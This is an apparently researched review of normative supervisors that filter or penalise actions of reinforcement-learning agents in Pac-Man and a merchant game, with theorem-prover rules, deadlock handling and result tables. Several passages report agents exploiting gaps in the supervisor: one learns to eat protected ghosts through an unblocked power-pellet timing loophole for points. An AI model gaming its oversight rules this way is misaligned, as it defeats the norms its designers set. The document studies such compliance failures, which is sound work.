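Pac-Man first learns its Q-values by playing the ordinary game without any norms. When it later plays under supervision, each move takes five steps:

1. The agent determines where it is and which moves the walls allow.
2. The supervisor translates the situation into facts and the norm base into rules.
3. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
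4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions and returns the rest to the agent.
5. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

The supervisor receives only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. It doesn't need the positions of the food pellets, because no norm concerns food.

Suppose Pac-Man stands in a vertical corridor, in column 2 and row 3. A scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. Pac-Man can go north, go south or stop, with Q-values of 260, 140 and 120. Without the supervisor, it would go north. The supervisor finds that going north is forbidden and returns the other two actions, so Pac-Man goes south. If going south had the highest Q-value, Pac-Man would go south with or without the supervisor.

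The norm base may also make an action obligatory. Pac-Man can take only one action at a time, so the supervisor adds rules that forbid all other actions when one is obligatory. Removing the forbidden actions then leaves only the obligatory one.

Unlike the shields described earlier, the supervisor needs no model of the environment, only the current facts and the norms. But it doesn't look ahead, and blocks an action only if that action itself breaks a norm.

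### From "do not eat ghosts" to "do not go north"

In the corridor, the supervisor gives the prover three facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared. The ban on going north then follows from three rules:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| vegan | ⇒ O(¬eat) |
| range | pacman_at_2_3, ghost_at_2_5 → in_north_range |
| strategy | scared, in_north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north) |

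"Vegan" has no conditions, so eating the ghost is forbidden. "Range" applies because the ghost is one step away from (2, 4), the cell that Pac-Man would enter. All the conditions of "strategy" now hold, so going north is forbidden.

The other four actions have similar rules. For "stop", the relevant cell is the one Pac-Man is already in, since a scared ghost can move into it. At every step, the supervisor writes range rules only for the current positions, because SPINdle slows down when a theory contains many rules.

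The rule "strategy" expresses the constitutive norm that going north counts as eating the ghost in this situation. Neufeld and colleagues wrote it as a conditional ban: if eating is forbidden and going north counts as eating, going north is forbidden. They needed this form because the supervisor removes an action only if the prover derives a ban on that very action. The more obvious translation, "north → eat", doesn't yield a ban on going north when combined with a ban on eating, because obligations in this logic are not closed under logical consequence.

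The chain from norm to action can be longer. In a variant from Neufeld's dissertation, the only regulative norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Pac-Man has to avoid the same moves as under the vegan norm, but the rules also include a reason for the ban.

The range rules implement the cautious assumption mentioned earlier, that any move which could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating it. They therefore treat a move that will almost certainly lead to eating a ghost the same as one that only might, which matters when Pac-Man has no permitted move left.

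### When every action is forbidden

Normative deadlock occurs when every available action violates some norm. Neufeld and colleagues give an example from one of their test games. One scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man, and the other is just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. He might eat a ghost if he goes either way, and he might also eat one if he stops, because the eastern ghost could walk into his cell, so the filter removes all three actions.

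The supervisor then runs a second algorithm to find the lesser evil:

1. It takes one of the available actions, for example going east, and adds the assumption O(east) to the facts.
2. It runs the prover again. A fact overrides any defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion, so the assumption defeats the rules that forbid going east.
3. It ignores the prover's conclusions and reads its log, which classifies every rule as applied, defeated or discarded. A discarded rule is one whose conditions do not hold.
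4. It calculates a score for the action: the number of rules applied minus the number of rules defeated.

After doing this for each action, the supervisor returns those with the highest score. If several tie, the agent again picks the one with the highest Q-value. In the vegan tests the procedure took 45.6 milliseconds on average.

The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher whose school interpreted the commands of the Vedas. When commands conflicted, his principle was to prefer the one that conflicts with the fewest others.

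In the example, the three actions tie under the vegan norm, so the supervisor provides no basis for choosing among them. The agent's choice then depends on the Q-values, which come from a game that rewards eating ghosts.

### The passive vegan

Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation modelled on Forrester's gentle murder: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They write it as

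eat ⇒ O(stop)

This rule applies only if the prover can derive that Pac-Man eats a ghost, but the algorithm assumes only that an action is obligatory. Neufeld's dissertation therefore adds rules such as "O(east) → eat", which apply when going east counts as eating. These rules treat the assumed obligation as if Pac-Man had already fulfilled it.

Take the same situation, and count only the ban on eating and the new duty to stop:

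| Assumed action | Ban on eating | Duty to stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | defeated | defeated | −2 |
| West | defeated | defeated | −2 |
| Stop | defeated | applied | 0 |

Each action counts as eating a ghost, so each defeats the ban and triggers the duty to stop. Going east or west also defeats that duty, because Pac-Man cannot stop and move at the same time. Without the duty to stop, all three actions would score −1.

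When the researchers ran the supervisor on this situation with the new norm, it recommended only "stop". It still recorded a violation, since Pac-Man could eat a ghost whatever it did. The supervisor thus preserves both duties, whereas a compliance specification in temporal logic loses one of them. The Pac-Man evidence for this is a single recorded situation, because the usual statistics, such as scores and ghosts eaten, hardly show whether Pac-Man was standing still.

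### What the score measures

The score counts rules, so it depends on how the designer writes them. Neufeld uses this deliberately in a variant called "unfair vegan" Pac-Man. The norm base already forbids eating any ghost, and Neufeld adds a separate ban on eating the blue one. The extra rule forbids nothing new, but in a deadlock, eating the blue ghost defeats two bans, while eating the orange ghost defeats only one. If Pac-Man has to eat one, it should therefore choose the orange ghost.

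Neufeld recommends such extra rules as a general way to prioritise one norm over another when their conclusions are not direct opposites, because the superiority relation only resolves conflicts between rules that contradict each other.

But a designer can also change the weights by accident. If a courier firm's contract and staff handbook both ban damaging parcels, and somebody enters both documents into the norm base, the ban counts twice. Splitting a norm has a similar effect. If the designer replaces "Do not endanger other road users" with one rule for pedestrians and another for cyclists, endangering a group that includes both breaks two rules instead of one.

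The score also doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. Suppose a self-driving car can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line and mounting an empty pavement. Staying in lane breaks the ban on hitting pedestrians but complies with the other two rules, so it scores 1. Swerving complies only with the ban and scores −1, so the supervisor would recommend staying in lane and hitting the pedestrian. To prevent this, the designer would need at least three copies of the ban, and perhaps more after adding another traffic rule.

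The score is not even a reliable count of violations, because applied rules raise it. Suppose two forbidden actions each break one ban, but the first also triggers a contrary-to-duty obligation and fulfils it. The first action then scores higher because it has one more applied rule, although both break exactly one norm. Neufeld concedes that there is no general proof that the recommended action breaks the fewest norms, and that the result depends on how the designer translates the constitutive norms.

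### Duties that several actions can fulfil

In the 2023 dissertation, Neufeld also identified a more basic fault in the original supervisor, which recognizes a violation only if the prover derives a ban on the action itself. This works for vegan Pac-Man, because a ban on eating forbids every move that counts as eating, but a duty to negotiate does not require every action that counts as negotiating.

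In Neufeld's 2024 example, a merchant under attack must negotiate. Unloading its goods counts as negotiating, and in this version so does singing. For simplicity, there is no ban on dangerous cells. The merchant should be free to unload or sing, but not to fight.

The original design could handle the case where unloading is the only way to negotiate. The designer would write "O(negotiate), attacked ⇒ O(unload)", and since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, the duty to unload would forbid fighting. Translating the norm about singing in the same way gives "O(negotiate) ⇒ O(sing)", and the two duties then conflict because each forbids the action the other requires. Ranking one above the other would be wrong, because either action is fine. Dropping the rules that allow only one action at a time would remove the conflict, but then nothing would forbid fighting.

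The norms imply a duty to unload or sing, but the logic cannot express this because the conclusion of a rule has to be a single literal.

The repair is to assume that the merchant performs an action, rather than that the action is obligatory, and then apply the test for violations from the previous section. The designer can now write the constitutive norms in the obvious way:

attacked, unload → negotiate

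sing → negotiate

If the merchant unloads or sings, the prover derives that it negotiates, which fulfills its duty. The prover cannot derive this if the merchant fights, so the supervisor removes fighting from the list, even if no rule mentions fighting.

The new test takes longer because the revised design runs the prover once for every available action, while the original runs it once per decision unless there is a deadlock. In a deadlock, the revised design needs no further runs because it can count the violations in the existing results. Neufeld's dissertation uses the revised design for the merchant but keeps the faster original for Pac-Man, where most of the norms are prohibitions.

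### Changing the norms and reporting violations

An agent that learns norms through rewards must be retrained from scratch after even a small change to those norms. Neufeld and colleagues present the supervisor as a way to avoid this retraining. To turn a vegan Pac-Man into a vegetarian one that may eat the orange ghost, they delete the rule that protects that ghost and leave the Q-values unchanged. Because the supervisor reasons at each step, the norms can even change while the agent is running.

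The supervisor also saves a violation report whenever it finds no compliant action. The report records the time, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the available actions and the ones the supervisor recommended. A researcher can feed the recorded situation back into the prover to see which norms applied. From the Q-values alone, the researcher could tell only that the agent preferred one action to another.

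In the 2021 tests, the reports helped Neufeld and colleagues identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm that forbids Pac-Man from entering these places when a ghost is near. They admit that this approach will not always work, since it may be impossible to write a sensible rule that keeps an agent out of every such situation. The researchers revised the norms by hand and leave automating that step to future work.

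### What the supervisor cannot see

The supervisor can only report violations that its norm base lets it recognize. In one vegetarian game, Pac-Man ate a protected blue ghost without violating any norm in the norm base. Both had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule counted the move as eating. The game then made the ghost scared before deciding which had eaten the other. According to Neufeld's dissertation, the absence of a violation report led to the discovery of this case.

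The same gap became more serious when Neufeld later trained an agent under the supervisor in a smaller maze. The agent learned to eat ghosts this way to earn points, since the supervisor never blocked it. The agent stopped when Neufeld added a norm against entering the cell with the power pellet.

This gap existed in a small game whose rules the researchers knew completely. They had to supply facts such as which ghosts can be eaten (only scared ones) and how far a ghost can move in one step. For other tasks, someone would have to write similar rules for every way an action could break a norm.

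The facts given to the supervisor must also be correct, as Waldner and colleagues' work with a robot arm showed. If the facts place a ghost one cell too far away, the range rule may not apply, and the supervisor will then allow a forbidden move. The proof that the filter returns only compliant actions assumes that both the facts and the rules are correct.

Even with perfect facts and rules, the supervisor cannot make the agent plan ahead. Neufeld describes a self-driving car whose planned route leads to a private road that it may not use. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road, so the car has to turn round and find another way. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car can only drive on illegally or reverse illegally. Planning the route with the norms in mind from the start would have avoided both problems.

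## What supervised agents did in Pac-Man

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on three Pac-Man agents. One chose its moves at random, and the other two learned from the game's score over 250 training games. The "safe" agent's training did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it learned to avoid both. The "hungry" agent could distinguish them and learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. Each combination of agent and norm base then played 1,000 test games in the 20 by 11 maze.

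| Norm base | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0% | −445.44 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1,208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | random | 0% | −449.13 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
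| Vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding risky places | hungry | 90.1% | 1,361.06 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −174.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | hungry | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan, switch | hungry | 90.6% | 1,215.83 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

### The vegan and vegetarian norms

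Without norms, the hungry agent ate 1.74 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, it ate 0.043, about 97.5% fewer, and won almost as often. Its average score fell by 398 points. Eating fewer ghosts accounts for about 339 of those points, and longer games may explain much of the rest, since the agent loses a point with every move.

Without a supervisor, the safe agent ate 0.067 ghosts per game and scored 1,208, nearly the same as the supervised hungry agent. A designer who wanted a vegan Pac-Man could therefore prevent most of the ghost-eating by never teaching the agent that scared ghosts are edible. Adding the supervisor still reduced the number of ghosts the safe agent ate in 1,000 games from 67 to 20.

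The vegetarian norm is a better test because the agent has to treat the two ghosts differently. The supervised hungry agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games, but still ate about nine-tenths as many orange ones as it did unsupervised. Without the supervisor, none of the three agents avoids blue ghosts while still eating orange ones.

The random agent's results provide little evidence about the supervisor. It never won a game, and even without norms it ate only 14 ghosts in 1,000 games, presumably because it seldom survived long enough to reach a power pellet.

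On an ordinary laptop, the theorem prover usually needed only about a millisecond per decision, and choosing the lesser evil took between 15 and 114 milliseconds. Neufeld and colleagues still consider the overhead substantial because the agent has to consult the supervisor before every move. They expect this to limit the method in systems that must process large amounts of data quickly.

### An agent that learned the ban from examples

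The ban on eating ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, in which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues produced the recorded examples of play artificially. They trained a Pac-Man agent with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and made it choose a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from 100 recordings, which rewards the player seemed to be pursuing. In this estimate, eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing the game. An agent trained on the estimated rewards averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,268.5 points per game.

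The full system added a second policy, trained only for points, and a component that chose between the two policies at each move. At moderate settings, the system learned to play for points while no ghost was scared and to switch to the ghost-avoiding policy as soon as one was. The figure of 0.03 is for the ghost-avoiding policy alone.

Neufeld and colleagues call their results comparable to these, and the data don't justify a stronger claim. Noothigattu's team tested the policy over 100 games, so 0.03 ghosts per game means three ghosts in total. The difference in score may come from the underlying agents rather than from how they learned the ban. Without the ban, Noothigattu's agent averaged 1,675.9 points and the hungry agent 1,607.6, a larger gap than the one between their vegan versions.

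### The two traps

Most of the remaining vegan violations happened because the supervisor had no permitted action to offer. The violation reports showed this in two positions. In the common one, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on either side. In the other, which came up once in 2,000 games, it was in a dead end and a scared ghost blocked the only way out.

Neufeld and colleagues proved that there are no others. Their argument counts the exits from Pac-Man's cell:

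1. **One exit.** Pac-Man is in a dead end. A single ghost next to it rules out both leaving and stopping.
2. **Two exits.** Pac-Man is in a corridor or a corner. Ruling out every action takes both ghosts, one for each exit.
3. **Three or four exits.** The two ghosts can block only two exits, so at least one move is still permitted.

The third step assumes that a ghost never blocks two exits at once. Under the supervisor's range rules, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man could block two, because it is one step from two of the cells Pac-Man might enter. This can happen only in an open two-by-two block of cells, so the argument works where corridors are one cell wide.

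The proof also covers only positions where every action is forbidden. Pac-Man can still eat a ghost through a move the supervisor allowed, as it did in the vegetarian game when it and the blue ghost stepped onto a power pellet at the same time.

That incident happened in an early batch of 100 games, played by an agent trained on only 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues then added the norm against entering risky places when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, but it won 87 games instead of 94. These batches are too small to read much into either change. In the later batches of 1,000 games, a better-trained Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won about equally often with or without the extra norm.

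The researchers think the extra training made the difference. The dead end, for example, contains no food, so a good player doesn't need to go there. So even with the same supervisor and norms, the agent's compliance depends partly on how well it plays.

Testing on a small number of games can also make the supervisor look better than it is. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues reported full compliance for the hungry vegan agent after 100 games. In a larger test a year later, the agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games.

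### Norms that cost Pac-Man the game

Ghosts become edible only when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so an agent that never eats one of these pellets can't eat a ghost. The "cautious" norm base therefore forbids Pac-Man to enter the two cells with power pellets. Under this norm base, the agent ate no ghosts, but its share of wins fell from 90.7% to 13.9%. It could still have won every game, since winning requires eating the ordinary food pellets but not the power pellets.

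Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. One is that the forbidden cells act like walls and create four new dead ends. If an ordinary ghost follows Pac-Man into one of them, Pac-Man lets the ghost catch it rather than step on the pellet, because the norms take precedence over the game.

The other reason is that the policy does not take into account that the supervisor is blocking its favourite move. Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a power pellet, stepping onto it has a Q-value of 300, and the discount factor is 0.9. If we ignore the ghosts, the other values are roughly:

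- **Stop:** −1 + 0.9 × 300 = 269. Pac-Man loses a point and can take the pellet on the next move.
- **Walk away:** −1 + 0.9 × 269 ≈ 241. Pac-Man first has to come back.

The supervisor removes the step onto the pellet, so Pac-Man stops. On the next move the three values are the same, so it stops again. The value of stopping depends entirely on a move the supervisor will never allow. Pac-Man stays where it is until the ghosts' movements change the values, and a ghost may catch it first.

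The plain vegan norm is less prone to this problem because it blocks a move only briefly, while a scared ghost is nearby, whereas the ban on entering the pellet's cell lasts all game.

The "over-cautious" norm base forbids Pac-Man from entering regions of three by four cells around the power pellets. These regions also contain food, so Pac-Man cannot win without breaking a norm, and it lost all 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues note that an agent that fails at its task rather than break a rule may suit some applications but will not suit others. The supervisor cannot balance the task against the rules, because it removes forbidden actions no matter how many points Pac-Man loses as a result.

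They suggest that an agent could avoid such standstills by learning its task and its norms together. Neufeld tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) by using the supervisor during training.

### When one violation permits the next

Two further norm bases relax the vegan norm after Pac-Man breaks it. Under "all-or-nothing", once Pac-Man eats one ghost, it may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first. In both, eating the first ghost is a violation, and eating later permitted ones falls under an exception.

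The all-or-nothing agent committed 55 violations in 1,000 games but ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them with permission. The switch agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. It probably ate fewer because of where the ghosts were. In the common trap, both ghosts are scared and close by, so an all-or-nothing Pac-Man that has eaten one can often go straight for the other. A switch Pac-Man has to eat the same ghost again, but that ghost has returned to the centre of the maze and is no longer scared, so Pac-Man needs a second power pellet.

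The supervisor enforced both norm bases as written. However, counting violations would understate how many ghosts the all-or-nothing agent ate, because it broke no norm in eating 42 of the 97.

Neufeld and colleagues were more surprised that first violations became more frequent. The plain vegan agent ate 43 ghosts in total, fewer than the 55 and 57 violations here. They infer that the permission let Pac-Man collect more reward for eating ghosts, so that this reward had a stronger effect on what it learned and it ended up in more positions where it could not avoid eating one. They suggest that an agent should perhaps not receive rewards from a violation.

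The data do not establish this explanation, partly because the increase may be due to chance. One vegan game ended with 1,708 points, which requires eating at least two ghosts, so the plain vegan agent broke its norm in at most 42 games. If it did so in 42, a difference as large as that between 42 and 55 would arise by chance in about one comparison in six. Chance is a less likely explanation if the number was lower.

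The proposed mechanism also requires the agent to keep learning while it plays under the norms. DeNero and Klein's *learningAgents.py (original)*, the Berkeley code for the game's learning agents, sets the learning rate to zero when training ends. If Neufeld and colleagues kept that setting, the policy could not change during the 1,000 test games. The permission could then have had an effect only if the supervisor was already active during the 250 training games. But Neufeld and colleagues describe the supervisor as working with behaviour the agent has already learned. A hungry agent that trained without norms has already received the full reward for every ghost it ate, and a later permission cannot make it pursue ghosts more strongly.

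Running a single trained policy, with no further learning, under both the vegan and the all-or-nothing norms could settle the question. If the all-or-nothing agent still committed more first violations, learning could not be the cause.

### What one small game can show

Pac-Man is convenient for this research because the researchers know all the rules, the program supplies the correct facts, and anyone can check from the game's records whether Pac-Man ate a ghost. The tests therefore give good evidence that a supervisor can enforce a simple prohibition on an agent with a strong incentive to break it.

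These results are weaker evidence of how often such an agent would be trapped elsewhere, because the tests used only one maze, with two ghosts that moved at random. Ghosts that chased Pac-Man or fled from it would produce different traps. When Neufeld and colleagues tested deep-learning agents in a smaller maze in 2026, they noted that ghosts are easier to avoid in the older, larger one.

It is also doubtful that the game tests ethical behaviour, though several of the papers suggest it does. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour of Noothigattu's agent moral. The rewards the agent learned mix points for food and for winning with a penalty for eating ghosts, so they do not form a separate moral standard for judging its actions.

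The supervised agent avoids this objection because its norms are separate from its rewards and it is clear which actions comply with them. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that researchers who start from a set of norms typically stipulate that the norms are moral or reflect human values. The results would be the same if the ban on eating ghosts were an arbitrary rule of the game.

Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that Pac-Man offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The norm bases in the table consist of prohibitions and exceptions to them, and none contains two conflicting duties. The table omits the contrary-to-duty norm about standing still because it is hard to tell from scores and ghost counts whether Pac-Man obeys it. An agent's behaviour after a violation is easier to measure in a game where violations are routine, such as the Travelling Merchant.

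## Using the supervisor to train the agent

A supervisor that only filters actions leaves the agent's plans unchanged. The car in the earlier example still heads for the private road, and the supervisor stops it from entering only once it has reached the end of a one-way street. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes the effect in a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets in a maze of 5 by 3 cells. An agent trained without norms won 68.5% of its games and scored 442 points on average. When the supervisor stopped it from eating the ghost, it won 46.6% and averaged 25 points. Neufeld therefore began to use the supervisor during training.

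### Blocking actions during training

In an early attempt, which Neufeld reports in the 2023 dissertation, the supervisor removed forbidden actions during training, and the agent then played without supervision. It ate the ghost in about half of its games. It won 54.8% of all its games, a lower share than an agent trained without the norm.

This happens because Q-learning estimates all start at zero, and the agent corrects an estimate only by trying the action. Suppose that after training, the permitted actions in some state have estimates of −3 and −8. The forbidden action still has its initial estimate of zero because the supervisor kept the agent from trying it, so it looks best once the supervisor is removed.

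Keeping the supervisor on after training avoids this problem. After Neufeld closed the loophole at the power pellet, the agent won 81.2% of its games in the small maze without eating a ghost while the supervisor was on. But in the larger maze, an agent trained to hunt ghosts learned almost nothing about the norm from training with the supervisor, and still ate 1.53 ghosts per game without it. Pac-Man sometimes has no permitted action in that maze, so the agent also ate ghosts during training and received 200 points each time.

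### A second reward

Norm-guided reinforcement learning leaves all actions available and penalises the forbidden ones. At each step the agent receives the ordinary reward for its task and a second reward, which is −1 if the supervisor finds that the action violates the norm base and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate Q-values for the two, which we can call task values and norm values.

Norm values let the agent plan ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, a legal turn that leads to an unavoidable violation three steps later has a norm value of −0.73, compared with 0 for a turn that leads to no violation. The car can therefore learn to stay out of the one-way street.

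A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher norm value in any state. Neufeld looks for the maximally compliant policy that does best at the task, and uses two methods to find it:

- **Lexicographic order:** the agent keeps only the actions with the highest norm value, then takes the one among them with the highest task value.
- **Weighted sum:** the agent multiplies the norm value by a weight, adds the task value, and takes the action with the highest total. If a maximally compliant policy exists, a suitable weight will produce the best one.

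### Why the size of the penalty does not matter

Designers who punish an agent for breaking rules usually have to guess how large the punishment should be. Neufeld proved that for the norm objective any negative number will do. A policy that is maximally compliant under one penalty is maximally compliant under every other:

1. The norm value of a policy is the penalty multiplied by the expected number of violating steps, with later steps discounted.
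2. Changing the penalty from p to q therefore multiplies the norm value of every policy by q/p, which is positive because both penalties are negative.
3. Multiplying all values by the same positive number does not change which is highest.

For example, if two policies have 0.5 and 2 expected violating steps, their norm values are −0.5 and −2 under a penalty of −1, and −50 and −200 under a penalty of −100. The first policy has the higher norm value under both penalties.

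With the lexicographic method, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because no task reward can make up for a lower norm value. With a weighted sum, the designer has to find a large enough weight instead of guessing the penalty, since multiplying either by ten has the same effect. If the weight is 100 and the penalty is −1, the agent still gains by eating a ghost worth 200 points.

### Results in Pac-Man

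Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in the small maze and 300 in a larger one with two ghosts, then tested each for 1,000 games. The norm base required Pac-Man to be benevolent, which in effect forbade eating ghosts.

| Maze | Trained on | Supervisor in tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | task | off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 851 |
| Small | task | on | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
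| Small | task and norms | off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 142 |
| Small | task and norms | on | 86.3% | 448.23 | 1 |
| Large | task | off | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 1,669 |
| Large | task | on | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 43 |
| Large | task and norms | off | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 34 |
| Large | task and norms | on | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 21 |

In the small maze, both methods of combining the values led to the same policy. Training on the norms undid the damage the filter had done to the agent's play, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts when unsupervised. These violations were avoidable, and Neufeld's agent committed them because it had not learned the best policy. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) reports an agent that won all of its 1,000 games in the same maze without eating the ghost.

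The agent also learns exceptions to the norms from the supervisor. When Neufeld added a strong permission to eat the blue ghost, the only ghost in the small maze, the agent trained on the norms played exactly like the one trained on the task alone.

Neufeld concludes that training on the norms works better than filtering in the large maze, presumably because the agent learns to avoid being trapped between two scared ghosts. But the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten could easily be due to chance. The evidence for combining training and filtering is stronger, since the agent then ate about half as many ghosts as with the filter alone.

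The large-maze agents approximate their Q-values with a linear function of features, which caused two problems. One was that the lexicographic agent never left its starting position. It could have eaten all the ordinary food with no risk of eating a ghost if it had avoided the power pellets. But the task value decides only between actions with exactly the same norm value, and approximated values are rarely equal, so a tiny error in favour of standing still is enough to keep Pac-Man there all game. The table therefore shows only the weighted-sum agent for the large maze.

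The second problem appeared when Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent kept avoiding both because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. So even when the supervisor judges actions correctly, the agent can fail to learn a norm if its features leave out something the norm depends on.

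### Why the pacifist merchant fights

Norm-guided reinforcement learning also led the pacifist merchant along the correct route, but the merchant fought when the bandits attacked.

In a dangerous cell, unloading violates only the ban on being there, while fighting also violates the duty to negotiate. Both actions receive a penalty of −1, because the penalty depends only on whether there is a violation. Both also end the attack, and the merchant then leaves the cell in the same way, so the two actions have equal norm values. The agent therefore chooses between them by task value, which favours fighting because the merchant keeps its goods.

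Neufeld had predicted this failure in 2022 from an abstract example. The theorem about the size of the penalty assumes that all violations carry the same penalty, so it does not cover the obvious remedy of penalising worse violations more. With graded penalties, the designer would again have to find values that produce the right behaviour, which becomes hard when there are many norms.

A related gap arises when one norm overrides another. A driver taking a dying child to hospital may have to exceed the speed limit. If the duty to hurry is superior, the logic derives no duty to keep to the limit, and the agent receives no penalty for speeding. This is fair if the emergency was bad luck. But an agent that causes such conflicts through its own choices isn't penalised either, so it has no reason to avoid them.

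### Counting violations

In the 2023 dissertation, Neufeld introduced a count of the norms that an action breaks, then tested it on the merchant in the 2024 paper. The supervisor assumes that the agent performs the action, runs the theorem prover once, and counts the violations. If the count is above zero, the penalty is −1, so one run gives both the count and the penalty.

The agent chooses its action in three stages:

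1. Keep the actions with the highest norm value.
2. Of these, keep the ones that break the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, take the one with the highest task value, choosing at random if several tie.

Suppose the merchant is under attack in a dangerous area one cell wide, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no further danger ahead. Ending the attack takes one step and leaving the area takes another, and both violate the ban, so the norm value is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A failed attempt to escape adds a step. The task values here are made up.

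| Action | Norm value | Norms broken now | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1.9 | 2 | 120 |
| Unload | −1.9 | 1 | 60 |
| Try to escape | −2.71 | 2 | 110 |

The first stage removes the attempt to escape, and the second removes fighting. Only unloading is left, so the merchant unloads regardless of the task values. In Neufeld's experiment, the trained merchant did unload in the area it could not avoid, and it walked around the other one.

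The norm value comes first because an action that breaks no norm now may lead to violations later. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. The merchant can either enter the second area and then have no more to cross, or avoid it and have to cross two others. The merchant chose to enter the second area and unloaded its goods each time it was attacked.

### Five violations or two

Neufeld proved that this policy minimises what the 2024 paper calls the expected non-compliance count. The proof is short:

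1. Give each step a cost of 1 if it violates at least one norm and 0 otherwise. The expected non-compliance count of a policy is the expected sum of these costs, discounted over time.
2. The penalty for a step is the same number with a minus sign, so the norm value of a policy is minus its expected non-compliance count.
3. The policy with the highest norm value therefore has the lowest count.
4. The first stage keeps only actions with the highest norm value, and the later stages choose among these, so they cannot make the count worse.

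The count is the number of steps that break a norm, although Neufeld sometimes describes it as the number of violations. Suppose an agent must choose between one step that breaks five norms and two successive steps that break one norm each. The first option has a norm value of −1 and the second −1.9, so the agent chooses to break five norms instead of two. The second stage would have rejected this choice, but the better option is no longer available when that stage is applied.

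The merchant's good behaviour depends on the same detail. Every extra step in the dangerous cell is a violation. If unloading took two steps and fighting still took one, unloading would have a norm value of −2.71 and fighting −1.9, so the merchant would fight again.

Discounting also distorts the count. A violating step now counts as 1, while violating steps seven and eight steps from now count as 0.48 and 0.43. The later two add up to only 0.91, so the agent would choose them over one immediate violation.

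### Adding up the violations

Schiehl instead made the penalty equal to the number of norms broken. The step with five violations then has a penalty of 5, while the two steps with one violation each have a total discounted penalty of 1.9, so the agent chooses the two steps. A merchant with this penalty would still unload if unloading took two steps, because the total would be 2.71, compared with 2.9 for fighting. If unloading took three steps, the total would rise to 3.44 and the merchant would fight. The designer can't easily prevent this, since every violation has the same weight.

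Schiehl also wanted to use neural networks, for which exact ties are a problem, so the agent treats two norm values as tied if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. For each design, Schiehl trained five agents for 19,000 games in the small maze and tested each for 1,000. The averages were as follows.

| Q-values stored in | Trained on | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
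|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | task | 81.8% | 525.70 | 586.2 |
| Neural network | task | 94.5% | 734.62 | 993.2 |
| Table | task and norms | 95.5% | 556.00 | 37.4 |
| Neural network | task and norms | 95.0% | 545.49 | 1.2 |

The neural-network agents achieved this without a supervisor during the tests. Four of the five ate no ghosts. After 9,000 training games, as many as Neufeld's agents had, one such agent won 98.7% of its games and also ate no ghosts.

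In the large maze, the neural-network agent won only 3% of its tests after 9,000 training games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. A network trained on the task alone won only 17.1% and ate 1,080, so the networks had not learned to play the game, let alone follow its rules. Schiehl suspects that the networks' settings did not suit the larger maze. The tolerance for norm values may also have contributed. It rose to 1 by the end of training, which equals the penalty for one violation, so the agent could treat eating a ghost and leaving it alone as equal. However, the same tolerance did no visible harm in the small maze.

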